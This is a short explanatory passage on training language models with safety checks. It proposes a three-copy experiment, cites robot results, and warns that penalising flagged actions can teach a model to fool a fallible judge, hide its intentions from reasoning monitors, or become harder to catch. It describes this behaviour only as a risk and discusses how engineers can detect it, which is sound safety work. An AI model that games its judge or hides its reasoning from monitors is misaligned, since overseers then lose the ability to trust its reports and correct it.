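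A direct test would train three copies of a model, one with silent refusals, one with penalised refusals and one with no check. It would then count the forbidden calls each copy proposes in a sandbox with the check off. Without such results for language models, the best guide is the navigation robot in the *CBF-RL* experiments, which depended far less on its filter when training included a safety reward. That reward used exact distances to obstacles, but a language model's penalty often has to come from a fallible judge, which the model may learn to fool.

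Penalising a model for actions that a monitor flags can teach it to avoid detection instead of avoiding those actions. OpenAI's guidelines keep the scoring programs from seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its intentions from monitors that read that reasoning. Similarly, a fall in the number of refused calls could mean that the model has stopped attempting them or only that it has become harder to catch. To tell which, engineers need evidence that wasn't used in training, such as an inspection of the accounts and files after each run.
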